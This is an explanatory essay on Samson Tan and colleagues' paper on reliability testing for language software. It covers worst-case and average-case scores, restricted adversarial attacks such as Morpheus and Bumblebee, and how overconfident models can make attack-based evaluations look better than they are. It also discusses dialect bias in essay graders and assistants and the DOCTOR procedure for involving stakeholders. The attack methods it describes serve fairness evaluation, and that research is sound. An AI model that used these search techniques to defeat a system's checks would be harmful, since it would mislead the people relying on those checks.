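# Samson Tan's "Reliability Testing for NLP Systems" and its case for accountability

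## What reliability means and why the authors want it tested

Natural language processing, or NLP, is the branch of computing that builds software to translate, classify, grade or write text. In *Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems* (2021), Samson Tan, Shafiq Joty and colleagues argue that such software needs rigorous tests before release to find out whether it works for the people it will affect and the kinds of language they use. They compare this with the safety the public already expects of household appliances and with established practice in aerospace. They propose using adversarial attacks, which researchers devised to make models fail, and restricting each attack to one kind of language variation, such as misspellings or non-standard grammar. Each attack then measures how badly a system can do on that kind of variation.

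Tan and colleagues published the paper in August 2021 in the proceedings of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Tan was then a doctoral student on an industrial programme between Salesforce, the business-software company, and the National University of Singapore (NUS). In NUS's profile *Tan, Min Rong Samson*, Tan describes the research as helping language software understand users regardless of which variety of a language they speak or how well they speak it. Joty worked at Salesforce and Nanyang Technological University, Kathy Baxter and Gregory Bennett at Salesforce, and Araz Taeihagh and Min-Yen Kan at NUS. Four of the six authors therefore worked for a company that sells language software of the kind they want tested. The paper contains an algorithm and two imagined scenarios but no experiment, so its case rests on reasoning and other people's findings.

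The authors define an NLP system as the whole pipeline for one task, from the raw input text to the output label or text. An essay grader counts even if it contains a language model, but a raw language model does not, because the authors find it unclear how to measure its performance. This exclusion fits poorly with one of their opening examples of harm, in which GPT-3, a language model, agreed with a suggestion of suicide. A stakeholder is anyone the system's predictions affect, directly or indirectly, including people who never use it.

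Developers usually judge a system by its held-out accuracy, the share of examples it gets right among those set aside before training. Tan and colleagues instead want results for each dimension along which real language varies, such as spelling, grammar, the mixing of two languages in a sentence, and gender pronouns. An adversarial attack alters inputs to lower a model's accuracy. The attacker adds the most damaging noise to an image, or changes the letters, word endings, words or sentence structure of a text.

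### Reliability rather than robustness

Researchers who study how models cope with unfamiliar input mostly use the term "robustness". Tan and colleagues prefer "reliability", taking both definitions from ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2017), an international vocabulary standard. Reliability is how well a system does the job set for it, over a stated length of time and in conditions specified in advance. Robustness is the degree to which a system or component works correctly despite "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions".

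The two definitions differ in how they classify unusual input. Under robustness, a sentence in Singapore's colloquial English counts as an invalid input or a stress, and a developer whose system copes with it has done something extra. Under reliability, the developer has to ask whether colloquial English belongs among the specified conditions. In a product for Singapore it plainly might, and if the specification leaves it out, the specification is wrong. NLP researchers commonly call text unlike their training data "noisy", and the authors chose the word "reliability" to challenge that habit. Calling a dialect noise treats its speakers as a fault in the input. Yet the authors use the word "noisy" themselves in the abstract, which describes systems working in "diverse and noisy environments".

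Engineers use "reliability" more broadly than the authors do. ISO 25000's *Reliability* gives the same definition and splits it into faultlessness in normal operation, availability, tolerance of hardware and software faults, and recovery after a failure. Tests of language variation relate to the first of these, and the authors add a claim about what "normal operation" includes.

### Harms that accuracy scores conceal

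The argument begins with harm from systems already in use. In October 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker who had posted a photograph of himself leaning against a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. According to The Guardian's *Facebook translates 'good morning' into 'attack them', leading to arrest* (2017), Facebook's translation service had translated the caption into Hebrew as "attack them", and no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. Police questioned him for several hours. They confirmed that the arrest was a mistake but, according to Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017), would neither confirm nor deny the other details.

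Facebook apologised for the error without giving a cause. Commenters on *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, suspected that a colloquial form had caused it, though they disagreed about how. If they were right, testing the software on dialect might have revealed the fault. But it would not have stopped officers from acting on a translation that nobody had checked.

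The evidence on essay grading, another of the paper's examples, is less clear than the authors suggest. They cite research in which software scored African-American men, among others, lower than human graders did on the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools. One of the two studies they cite, Ramineni and Williamson's *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (2018), does report notable gaps for certain groups. But the test's operators used the software's score to check the human one, with set limits for disagreement, and this prevented the gaps from harming candidates' results. Ramineni and Williamson also considered that the software, the human graders or both might be at fault.

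On the GRE, a safeguard contained the gap in scores. The concern is stronger wherever software grades alone, and it persists. Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, observe that large language models increasingly score student essays. The Hechinger Report describes research by Johnson and Zhang in which GPT-4o gave lower marks than human graders and lowered Asian American students' marks slightly more, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

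A system can score well on held-out data and still fail often for some groups of users. Suppose 2 per cent of the test examples come from speakers of a minority dialect, and the system gets half of those wrong and everything else right. Its accuracy is still 99 per cent. Held-out data also comes from the same source as the training data, so it has the same gaps. If the dialect is missing from both, the system's measured accuracy is 100 per cent.

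Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured something similar with negation. They tested two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on film reviews to label text as positive or negative. On held-out sentences containing a negation, BERT was right 91.5 per cent of the time and RoBERTa 93.9 per cent. The researchers then wrote sentences with a few neutral words between the negation and the praise ("I don't think, given my history with airplanes, that this is an amazing staff"). BERT failed on 74 per cent of these and RoBERTa on 30 per cent.

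### Why hand-made tests fall short

Those sentences came from CheckList, a method and software tool that won the best paper award at ACL in 2020. It tests what a program does without looking inside it, an idea borrowed from software engineering. Users fill in a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as knowing vocabulary, understanding negation, handling names, and tolerating typing errors. One column holds simple sentences with known answers. Another holds changes that should not affect the output, such as swapping one place name for another in a complaint about an airline. The last holds changes that should push the output in a known direction, as when the tester adds "You are lame" to a complaint and expects the output not to become more positive.

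Products already on the market did badly. Google's sentiment analysis service changed its prediction in 20.8 per cent of the place-name swaps and misjudged 54.2 per cent of sentences like "The food is not poor". Ribeiro and colleagues also gave 18 practitioners two hours to test a model. Those who had CheckList's templates and list of capabilities found an average of 6.2 bugs worth fixing, compared with 2.2 for those who worked unaided.

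Tan and colleagues call CheckList an invaluable first step but object that its test cases are "largely manually constructed". They argue that people cannot work out which inputs will make a large model fail, so the cases people think of are unlikely to be the worst ones, and the system looks more reliable than it is.

The first part of this is overstated. CheckList's users write templates, and the software generates many test cases from them, alters existing text and fills blanks with a language model's suggestions. The practitioners who had the templates produced an average of 198 cases per test. The second part holds. However many cases its users generate, CheckList reports the failure rate on those cases and has no step that uses the model's answers to look for a worse one. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves list worst-case security problems among the things it does not directly cover.

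Researchers build challenge datasets by having people write more and harder examples. Tan and colleagues call these datasets the gold standard but object to their cost. They cite Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019), who paid online workers 60,000 dollars for the 96,567 questions and answers about Wikipedia passages in *DROP*. That figure overstates the cost of a test, since about 80 per cent of the questions were training data. At the average of 62 cents each, the 9,622 test questions come to about 6,000 dollars. The real figure would be higher, because the budget also paid for extra answers to validate the development and test questions, but it would still be a fraction of 60,000 dollars.

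DROP better illustrates a different weakness. Dua and colleagues accepted a question only if one particular model, BiDAF, could not answer it. That made the questions hard for BiDAF, but there is no reason to expect them to be the hardest possible questions for any other system. A tester who wants each system's worst case has to start again with each one, so the work grows with the number of systems.

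Challenge datasets also change several things at once. A new collection of forum posts, for example, may differ from the training data in spelling, grammar, subject and length, so you can't tell from a drop in the score which difference caused it. Tan and colleagues argue that a separate dataset for each dimension would cost too much "due to combinatorial explosion". That is not quite right, because ten dimensions need only ten datasets. The number explodes only if dimensions are combined (ten that are each present or absent give 1,024 combinations), and testing one dimension at a time doesn't cover those combinations anyway.

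The remaining option is to have software search for the failures. Adversarial attacks already do this, but many alter a text along several dimensions at once and may produce sentences that nobody would write. The authors therefore propose confining each attack to a single dimension. They present these restricted attacks as a complement to challenge datasets, for use where real examples are scarce.

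### Attacks as a test of fairness

Seven months before the ACL paper appeared, Tan had co-written *Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021), which presented a toolkit that already included adversarial attacks. *Robustness Gym* criticized existing tools for limiting users to one style of evaluation each. CheckList, for instance, could not perform attacks. The new toolkit combined four styles: scores on a chosen slice of the data, such as short reviews; alterations to the text; separate evaluation datasets; and attacks.

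Goel and colleagues tried it for three hours on a commercial Salesforce sentiment system, without running an attack or having access to the model's internals. The team that built the system cared most about bias against identity groups, but Goel and colleagues found no loss of performance on nine identity-related words. Performance did fall by up to 18 per cent on some topics, by 6 per cent under simulated typing errors and paraphrases, and by 5 per cent on a public dataset.

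The advice that comes with Goel and colleagues' toolkit sorts evaluations by goal. For bias, they suggest existing datasets, slices or hand-crafted alterations. They recommend attacks for testing security, such as when a spammer tries to get past a filter, but advise against them when computing power is short. In the reliability paper, Tan and colleagues use the spammer's technique to test how badly a system might treat ordinary users who spell or inflect words differently and mean no harm.

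Tan and his co-authors also thought the earlier tools served too narrow a group. CheckList and Robustness Gym help development teams examine their own models, but neither has a procedure for linguists, ethicists or representatives of the affected public to help decide what the tests should cover. DOCTOR, the paper's six-step procedure, is meant to give them that role.

### Appliances, aircraft and language

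Much of the paper's appeal comes from its comparison with engineering. People expect an electrical appliance not to give them a harmful shock, and the authors want language software to meet a similar minimum standard of safety and fairness. They also liken their tests to boundary value testing, in which a programmer tries inputs at the extremes of the range a program should handle, such as 1 and 31 for a form that asks for the day of the month.

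SEBoK's *Reliability (glossary)*, an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, defines reliability as a probability and requires an explicit statement of the function, the operating conditions, what counts as a failure, and the time scale. This is manageable for a kettle, whose maker prints the voltage on the base. For automated essay-grading software, only the function is easy to state. There is no agreed limit to the English a student might write, so there is no clear boundary at which to test it. Failure is also harder to define. Ramineni and Williamson found that human graders seemed to follow conditional rules while the software added up weighted features, so a disagreement between them need not be a fault in either. English usage also changes over time, unlike mains voltage, so a passing test result goes out of date.

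A worst-case test also can't be used to compute the glossary's probability. Tan and colleagues point out that such a test requires knowing only which variations are possible, not how often they occur. That makes it practical for dialects with little recorded text. But a very poor score shows only that some plausible spelling or phrasing will make the system fail, not whether one user in ten writes that way or one in a million.

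The comparison still holds, because people also had to agree on the operating conditions for appliances and aircraft. The authors want the same done for language, one use at a time. In their example of Singapore's schools, someone would have to rule that software grading a history essay must ignore unconventional grammar, and then decide which variety of English to use as the standard when the exam tests grammar.

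## Average-case and worst-case tests of one kind of variation

Suppose Singapore's schools have ruled that software grading history essays must ignore unconventional grammar. Tan and colleagues give a short algorithm, the General Reliability Test, for measuring how well a system meets such a requirement. Its user supplies a set of ordinary examples, the desired output for each, a way of scoring the system's actual output against the desired one, and a source of variants along the chosen dimension. For grammar, the source might be a program that changes the endings of nouns and verbs.

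### How the test produces a score

The test takes one example at a time, generates a group of variants, runs the system on each and scores every output. An average-case test keeps the mean of those scores. A worst-case test keeps the lowest score, along with the variant that produced it. Either way, the test then averages what it has kept over all the examples. With n examples, and with sᵢⱼ as the score on variant j of example i:

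average case = (1/n) Σᵢ meanⱼ(sᵢⱼ)

worst case = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ(sᵢⱼ)

The desired output is often the original label, because the variation should make no difference. But if the exam tests grammar, an essay with an added grammatical error should get a lower mark, and the tester can set that mark as the desired output.

Take four exam answers with three variants each, and score 1 when the grader gives the right mark and 0 when it does not:

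| Answer | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| All four | | | | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The grader grades ten of the twelve variants correctly, so its average-case score is 0.83. Its worst-case score is only 0.50, because two of the four answers have a variant that it grades incorrectly. If both errors had been on variants of answer B, the average-case score would still be 0.83, but the worst-case score would be 0.75. The worst-case score depends on how many answers have at least one error, not on the total number of errors.

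Tan and colleagues point out that removing the average-case branch and the restriction to one dimension leaves an ordinary adversarial attack.

The restriction matters because an unrestricted search can change what the right answer is. *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from BERT-Attack, a popular method that uses a language model to propose replacement words. In a positive film review, BERT-Attack changed "I love the way" to "I hate the way". The classifier changed its label, as it arguably should have, and the attack counted this as a success. A search restricted to verb endings could not have made that swap.

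### Morpheus and Bumblebee

Tan had already helped build two attacks of this restricted kind. Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020) presented one of them, Morpheus, at ACL in *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations*. Morpheus changes inflections, the word forms that mark features such as number and tense. Learners of English and speakers of many dialects often inflect words differently from standard English.

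Morpheus goes through a sentence word by word. For each noun, verb or adjective, it tries the other inflected forms, usually fewer than five, and keeps the one that most increases the model's error before moving to the next word. If these changes don't make the model fail, Morpheus makes a second pass in the opposite direction. For example, it turned "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" into "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?" BERT answered "2018" to the original question but gave no answer to the altered one.

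*Code-Mixing on Sesame Street* (Tan and Joty, 2021) introduces Bumblebee, which mixes languages within a sentence, as many multilingual people do. Tan and Joty used XNLI, a dataset in which a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Each example is available in 15 languages. Bumblebee matches phrases in the English sentence to phrases in its translations, then searches for the substitutions that reduce the system's performance most. When it replaced "the people were traveling to" with the French "les gens allaient", a multilingual model called XLM-R stopped classifying the second sentence as following from the first.

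Both studies also made the same kinds of change at random, which amounts to a rough average-case test:

| System and task | Unaltered text | Random changes | Search for the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, answering questions (F1) | 81.19 | 74.13 | 57.47 |
| SpanBERT, answering questions (F1) | 88.52 | 84.88 | 69.47 |
| Transformer-big, English to French (BLEU) | 43.16 | 30.41 | 20.57 |
| XLM-R-large, XNLI (accuracy) | 79.85 | 75.04 | 8.18 |

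F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one, and BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human translator's. The first two rows cover only answerable questions, but the models were also trained on unanswerable ones. The score of a BERT version trained only on answerable questions fell less, from 93.14 to 82.79. The Morpheus researchers concluded that being able to give no answer made the models more fragile, because they tended to choose that option when the grammar was unfamiliar.

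The Morpheus results also support running a new search on each system. Sentences that an older model, BiDAF, had failed on lowered BERT's score from 81.19 to 72.21. When Morpheus searched on BERT itself, the score fell to 57.47.

The drop to 8.18 applies only to a user who can draw on 15 languages in a pair of sentences. Tan and Joty also tried narrower mixtures on the smaller XLM-R-base, which scored 74.06 on unmixed text. It scored 52.17 when they allowed only English and Chinese, a plausible pair in Singapore, and 3.53 when they allowed all 15 languages. People have to choose which languages to allow before any search begins, and that choice accounts for most of the difference between a mediocre result and a disastrous one.

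### Is the worst score a lower bound?

Tan and colleagues claim that when testers restrict a search to one dimension, performance on the variants it finds is a "valid lower bound" for that dimension. Tan and Joty were rightly more cautious in earlier work, writing that such performance "could act as a lower bound".

The General Reliability Test only samples variants, so unless it covers every possible variant, the true worst case may be worse than the lowest score it finds. That score is therefore an upper bound on worst-case performance, not a lower bound. It is safer to use it as a pessimistic estimate of how ordinary users will fare, since the minimum is never higher than the mean over the same variants. Even that holds only if the variants resemble what people write.

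A search can miss inputs that do more damage than the ones it finds. Bumblebee normally leaves Hindi words in Hindi script, although people who mix Hindi with English often write both in Latin letters. XLM-R-large scored 61.35 on English mixed with Hindi in Hindi script. When Tan and Joty converted the Hindi to Latin letters, the score fell another 19 points, to 41.97. A tester who used only Hindi script would have missed that drop. Morpheus settles each word before going on to the next, so it can miss a combination of changes that do damage only together.

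The score also depends on how hard the tester looks. Suppose each variant of a sentence has an independent 5 per cent chance of making the system fail. The average-case score is then about 95 per cent however many variants you try. The worst-case score is 0.95 multiplied by itself once for each variant:

| Variants per sentence | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% |
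| 20 | 95% | 36% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.6% |

The system is the same in every row. But the algorithm does not set the number of variants, so a worst-case score means little unless the tester also reports that number. Testers can compare two systems' worst-case scores only if they ran the same search on both.

In practice, failures cluster in certain sentences. Chen, Gao and colleagues built a toolkit, RobTest, that measures average and worst performance separately for eight kinds of change, including typing errors, synonyms and inflections. They used it to test how well RoBERTa-base, a language model, classified film reviews as positive or negative, with 1,000 sentences and at least 100 variants of each. The model was right 95.3 per cent of the time on unaltered text. With typing errors in about 5 per cent of the characters, its accuracy was 90.1 per cent on average and 35.5 per cent at worst.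 If the failures had been independent, the model would have misclassified at least one variant of almost every sentence, but it classified every variant correctly for about a third of the sentences.

These typing errors came from a version of the test that simulates malicious users and may alter several letters in one word. An ordinary typist's errors might be less severe.

RobTest can also use the model's confidence to guide the search. It masks each word in turn, measures how much the confidence changes, and then alters the words that affect it most. The guided search lowered the mean score from 90.1 to 71.7, but its worst-case score was 66.3, compared with 35.5 for unguided sampling. Running only the guided search would therefore have overestimated the worst-case score by about 31 points. Chen, Gao and colleagues suggest that the guided search missed some failures because it left the less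 important words unchanged.

### Sentences that nobody would write

Invalid variants cause the opposite error, making the system's score too low. If a change alters the meaning of a sentence, the system may be right to change its answer, but the test will count the new answer as wrong. Chen, Gao and colleagues asked annotators to check samples from three representative attacks. Only 20 per cent of the samples from a synonym attack kept their original label and meaning. The figures were 25.5 per cent for an attack that uses a language model to propose words and 31.5 per cent for one that adds typing errors.

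Those figures do not discredit the 35.5 above, because annotators also checked RobTest's own changes and judged nearly all of the slight typing errors valid. They looked at 50 successful alterations for each kind and degree of change:

| Kind of change | Valid at 5% altered | Valid at 30% altered |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors (malicious version) | 96% | 26% |
| Inflections | 100% | 100% |
| Synonyms | 44% | 20% |

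The percentage altered refers to characters for typing errors and to words for the other two.

This partly supports Tan and colleagues. A search confined to inflections, as in Morpheus, produces variants that nearly always keep their meaning. But confining a search to one dimension isn't enough, because synonyms are also a single dimension and more than half of even the lightest substitutions were invalid. The degree of change needs a limit too. RobTest handles this by combining scores from several degrees of change, with half the weight on the slightest, which gives the model an overall worst-case score of 21.4 for typing errors.

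A variant can keep its meaning and still be something that no one would write. For the Morpheus study, crowdworkers judged 130 altered questions that had sharply lowered a model's score. Native speakers of American English said in 14 per cent of their ratings that no human could have written the question. The figure was 6 per cent among crowdworkers in general, perhaps because people who speak other languages recognise more of the errors. The researchers conceded that Morpheus searches for changes that defeat the model, not for mistakes that real learners make. This problem is more serious in a worst-case test, because one unnatural variant among a hundred barely changes the mean, but if the system fails on it, that failure determines the worst-case score for the example.

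Tan and colleagues raise the same doubt near the end of the reliability paper. Using a test for speakers of African American English as an example, they ask whether anyone could guarantee in practice that every sentence a program generates belongs to that variety. They leave the answer to future research, suggesting better generators or human feedback. This doubt is hard to reconcile with their earlier claim of a "valid lower bound". A program may make the score too low by generating unrealistic dialect, or too high by omitting features of the real dialect.

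### Overconfident models

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) later showed that a model can also pass a worst-case test without being any more reliable. Many attacks try changes to the input, check whether each one makes the model less confident in the right answer, and build on those that do. If a model reports almost 100 per cent confidence whatever the input, these attacks have no way to identify which changes help.

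Raina and colleagues produced this effect deliberately in DeBERTa, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews. A classifier computes a raw score for each label and converts these scores into probabilities. Dividing all the raw scores by the same small number, called the temperature, pushes the top probability towards 100 per cent but leaves the order of the labels unchanged, so the model gives the same answers as before. Yet its accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms, rose from 17.82 to 54.35 per cent.

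Raina and colleagues then recalibrated the model by choosing a temperature that made its confidence match how often it was right. They ran the attack on the recalibrated copy and fed the resulting sentences to the overconfident model, whose accuracy again dropped to 17.82.

A developer can cause the same illusion by accident. One method of training models to resist attacks appeared to raise accuracy under TextFooler to 56.54 per cent, but after recalibration accuracy was only 18.36 per cent. Another change to training, whose benefit did survive recalibration, raised accuracy from 18.79 to 26.83 per cent. Raina and colleagues recommend recalibrating before any evaluation of robustness. Recalibration requires the model's raw scores and some labelled data.

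The General Reliability Test avoids the problem if testers sample variants and mark each answer right or wrong, because overconfidence does not change the answers. But this is less efficient, because right-or-wrong marks don't show which change to try next. The Morpheus researchers warn against guiding a search with measures that stay flat until the model fails. Testers need graded scores to find rare failures efficiently, and an overconfident model makes those scores useless.

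### Dialect tests on newer models

More recent experiments have directly measured the effect of dialect on models that people use as assistants. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested three small models, Gemma-2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini. They rewrote questions from three benchmarks with Multi-VALUE, a program that applies documented grammatical rules of different varieties of English. It can turn "She is always studying" into "She always be studying".

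On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from Google users, Singaporean English did the most harm:

| English variety | Gemma-2B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 71.3 | 85.4 | 87.7 |
| African American | 67.7 | 82.6 | 85.8 |
| Singaporean | 66.5 | 79.8 | 84.6 |

Pan and colleagues give more weight to a different comparison, which counts only the questions a model answered correctly in standard English. Their headline figure, a loss of up to 20 per cent, comes from this comparison. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini lost 7.7 points on BoolQ in Singaporean English, rather than 3.1.

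The larger figure can be misread, because it leaves out every question that a model got wrong in standard English and right in dialect. On MMLU, a harder benchmark of exam questions, Gemma-2B lost 21.6 points in Singaporean English by the conditional measure, but its overall accuracy was 34.1 per cent in both varieties. It must have gained about as many correct answers as it lost, which suggests that many of its answers were guesses.

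The breakdown by grammatical rule is more useful to a developer, because a dimension as broad as "dialect" would hide how much each rule contributes to the loss. Pan and colleagues looked closely at three rules: "it" in place of "there" (as in "it's a problem here"), leaving out "is" or "are" before a noun, and "y'all". Each accounted for at least 45 per cent of the loss on the questions it affected.

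The synthetic variants may be too easy. Pan and colleagues cite other research in which models lost more accuracy on African American English written by people than on Multi-VALUE's imitation of it, so the imitation overstated how well those models handled the dialect.

Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, used the same program to test email assistants, mainly ones running on gpt-5.6-terra. One task was to answer questions from an archive of emails. The others, from benchmarks called ToolTalk and WorkBench, required an agent to carry out requests by using software tools. The changes below are in percentage points, and asterisks mark those that were statistically significant before any correction for the number of comparisons:

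| Version of the request | Email questions | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (score) | 92.8 | 52.7 | 90.7 |
| Singaporean English | −2.6* | −8.7* | −7.0* |
| Indian English | −3.9* | −14.7* | −1.9 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7* | −6.8 | −0.4 |
| Black South African English | −2.7* | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Indirect phrasing | −3.2* | −22.4* | −10.7* |

Better models have not eliminated the problem. Of the three models the researchers ran on email questions and ToolTalk, gpt-5.6-terra scored highest on the original requests, but dialect affected it significantly in six of eight comparisons, compared with four for gpt-5.4-mini and none for Kimi-K2.6. Indirect requests, which hint at what the user wants, did more harm than any dialect on both agent benchmarks. On ToolTalk, they mostly led agents to omit required actions and did not significantly increase wrong actions, so a user might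 not notice the failure.

Chen, Dutt and colleagues call their dialect condition "a deliberate worst case" because they set the program to apply each variety's features at the highest density. This differs from Tan and colleagues' worst case, because each request had only one version per dialect and the researchers did not use the agents' responses to look for a more damaging one. With a single variant, the mean and minimum scores are equal. The sentence with the most dialect features also may not be the hardest. An agent might handle a request full of Singaporean grammar but fail on one with a single dropped verb.

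## Who decides what a system must withstand

The researchers who tested email assistants on four dialects chose those dialects themselves. Tan and colleagues want affected people to have a say in such choices through DOCTOR, whose name is an acronym of its six steps:

| Step | Who acts | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| Define reliability requirements | Experts and stakeholder advocates, with policymakers | Dimensions to test, a measure of performance and a pass mark for each dimension |
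| Operationalize dimensions as distributions | NLP practitioners | A source of variants for each dimension |
| Construct tests | Test builders, preferably separate from the developers | Average-case and worst-case tests |
| Test the system and report results | The development team, a company's internal testers or a regulator | Scores on each dimension, plus the altered examples, kept for audit |
| Observe the deployed system | The team or company running it, with the people affected | Complaints and evidence of harm |
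| Refine requirements and tests | Not specified, but presumably the first group again | New dimensions, priorities or pass marks |

Stakeholder advocates represent the people a system will affect. They and the experts first study the communities that will use the system and what it could do to their lives. They then decide which dimensions to test, which metric to use, and how low a score is acceptable on each dimension.

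"Reliability Testing for NLP Systems" assigns experts from different fields to identify the dimensions to test. Linguists suggest general features of language, such as alternative spellings. Domain experts know the quirks of the task, for example that an essay grader should not reward length. Ethicists and social scientists cover sensitive attributes such as ethnicity and disability. Because nobody can test everything, the advocates help to rank the proposed dimensions, while the experts check that each one is feasible to test. Ethicists then set the pass marks after consulting everyone else.

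### Making a concern specific enough to test

A tester cannot do much with the dimension "gender", because it isn't clear what to change in the text. With "gender pronouns", the tester can swap "he" for "she" and see whether the output changes. "Reliability Testing for NLP Systems" therefore requires every dimension to be specific enough that a program or a person can produce examples of it. The narrower dimension covers less of the original concern, though, because a system might treat "he" and "she" alike and still treat women's names differently from men's.

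"Reliability Testing for NLP Systems" lists possible dimensions in three groups. The first covers linguistic phenomena, including punctuation, emojis, word endings, vocabulary, idioms, word order and formality. The second covers sensitive attributes, mostly through things a tester can alter, such as pronouns, personal names, place names and adjectives associated with disability. The third covers malicious attacks, which are methods a hostile user might try, sorted by whether the attacker can see inside the model.

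The list is useful for prompting ideas but uneven. It has no category for the quirks of particular tasks, although "Reliability Testing for NLP Systems" puts domain experts in charge of finding them. "Cross-cultural differences" is no easier to sample from than "gender". Names appear under gender, race and religion, so a tester who swaps one name for another may vary all three at once.

Dividing a dimension too finely also causes problems. When Pan and colleagues applied several grammatical rules of Singaporean English together, the loss in performance differed from the sum of the losses from each rule alone, so a system could pass a test of each rule separately and still do badly on the dialect.

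### Marking essays in Singapore

In the main example in "Reliability Testing for NLP Systems", Singapore's education ministry sets requirements for all essay-grading software in its schools. Singaporeans use a prestige variety of English, a colloquial variety, Chinese, Malay, Tamil and many other languages. Schools teach every subject except languages in English, but a significant part of the population does not speak English at home. People who are fluent in the prestige variety also tend to have higher socioeconomic status.

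Software that marks down unfamiliar English would tend to mark down poorer students and those who speak English as a second language. Software that is too sensitive to spelling would do the same to dyslexic students. A student who loses enough marks may not get into the degree course they want.

The ministry's requirements should depend on what the exam is for. A student who writes "In 1942 the British surrender to Japan" has the history right, and the missing past tense has no bearing on their knowledge of it. "Reliability Testing for NLP Systems" calls for a content mark to stay the same when only grammar, sentence structure, simplicity of vocabulary, answer length or the spelling of non-keywords changes. The software must still recognise nonsense written to fool it. In a grammar test, the student should lose marks for the missing tense, which is relevant to the skill being tested, but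 not for a spelling mistake.

Some of this is harder to apply than it looks. A longer history answer often contains more evidence, so a tester who shortens one has to keep every point. Someone also has to list the keywords whose spelling counts. "Reliability Testing for NLP Systems" proposes bringing in subject teachers, linguists and computer scientists, and having student unions or representative focus groups speak for the students.

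Singapore's ministry now has a real marking tool, Markly. Tushara (2026) reports in *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* that geography teachers in secondary schools and junior colleges can use it, and that some secondary schools are piloting it for history, social studies and English. Markly groups its feedback under content and language use, much as Tan and colleagues recommend, and teachers review all of it before students see it. The ministry is gathering feedback from teachers and schools before it decides how to use the tool, and under DOCTOR it would also consult students.

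One teacher in the pilot first gave Markly three to five scripts he had marked so it could learn his style. If those scripts affect how harshly it judges as well as how it phrases comments, a single test of Markly would not cover every teacher's version.

Telling a language model to ignore grammar may not make it do so. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They rewrote every answer in three ways while trying to keep its content the same, then asked two models to mark all the versions out of ten. The instructions told the models not to penalise grammar, style or non-standard English. The essays lost marks anyway:

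| Change to the essay | Marks lost, Llama 3.3 70B | Marks lost, Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

All six losses were statistically significant, but only one of the 12 in mathematics and programming was. This is close to the test needed for the history requirement, but the study is small and its answers are artificial. An argument rewritten in slang may lose some precision, so even a fair marker might give it a lower mark. We can't rule that out from the human scores, because Jadhav and colleagues assigned them to each question and not to each rewritten answer. Neither model was a good grader to begin with, since their marks correlated only weakly with the human ones (0.32 for Llama and 0.34 for Qwen).

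*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) used 12,100 real essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, with 1,100 from each of 11 first languages. Human raters had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. A Gemma 3 model trained on 480 other essays scored them from 0 to 5. Within each band, the model gave speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points more than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

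That may not be bias, because the bands are wide and, as Gayed accepts, the European writers may really have been nearer the top of each one. The study's figures lend this some support. A group with more strong writers would probably have more essays near the top of every band, and how favourably the model scored each group closely follows the share of its essays in the high band. German speakers had the largest share (61.2 per cent) and the model scored them most favourably, while Japanese speakers had the smallest (17.1 per cent) and, with Korean speakers, were scored least favourably.

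*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) found that GPT-4o's error in scoring essays by non-native speakers was larger when it correctly identified them as non-native. The identification may not have caused the larger error, since essays with many traces of another language may be both the easiest to identify and the hardest to score.

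### When the right answer depends on the speaker

The second example in "Reliability Testing for NLP Systems" is software that looks for violent posts on an American social media platform. Someone may die if the software misses a real threat, and the company may report an innocent user to the police if it raises a false alarm. Earlier research found that such software flags African American English as toxic more often than other English, so the communities that receive many of the threats also suffer many of the false alarms. Tan and his coauthors want the result not to depend on dialect, spelling, idiom or the mixing of languages.

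Tan and his coauthors treat reclaimed slurs differently. These are insults that members of the targeted group have adopted for their own use. They want the software to leave such a word alone when a member of the group uses it and to flag it when an outsider does.

A member of a group and an outsider can post identical words. Suppose a tester enters the same post twice, once as a member's, which the system should leave up, and once as an outsider's, which it should flag. A system that reads only the text will treat both copies alike, so it must get one right and one wrong. Every such system therefore has an average score of 0.5 on the pair and a worst score of 0, so the test can't be used to tell good ones from bad ones.

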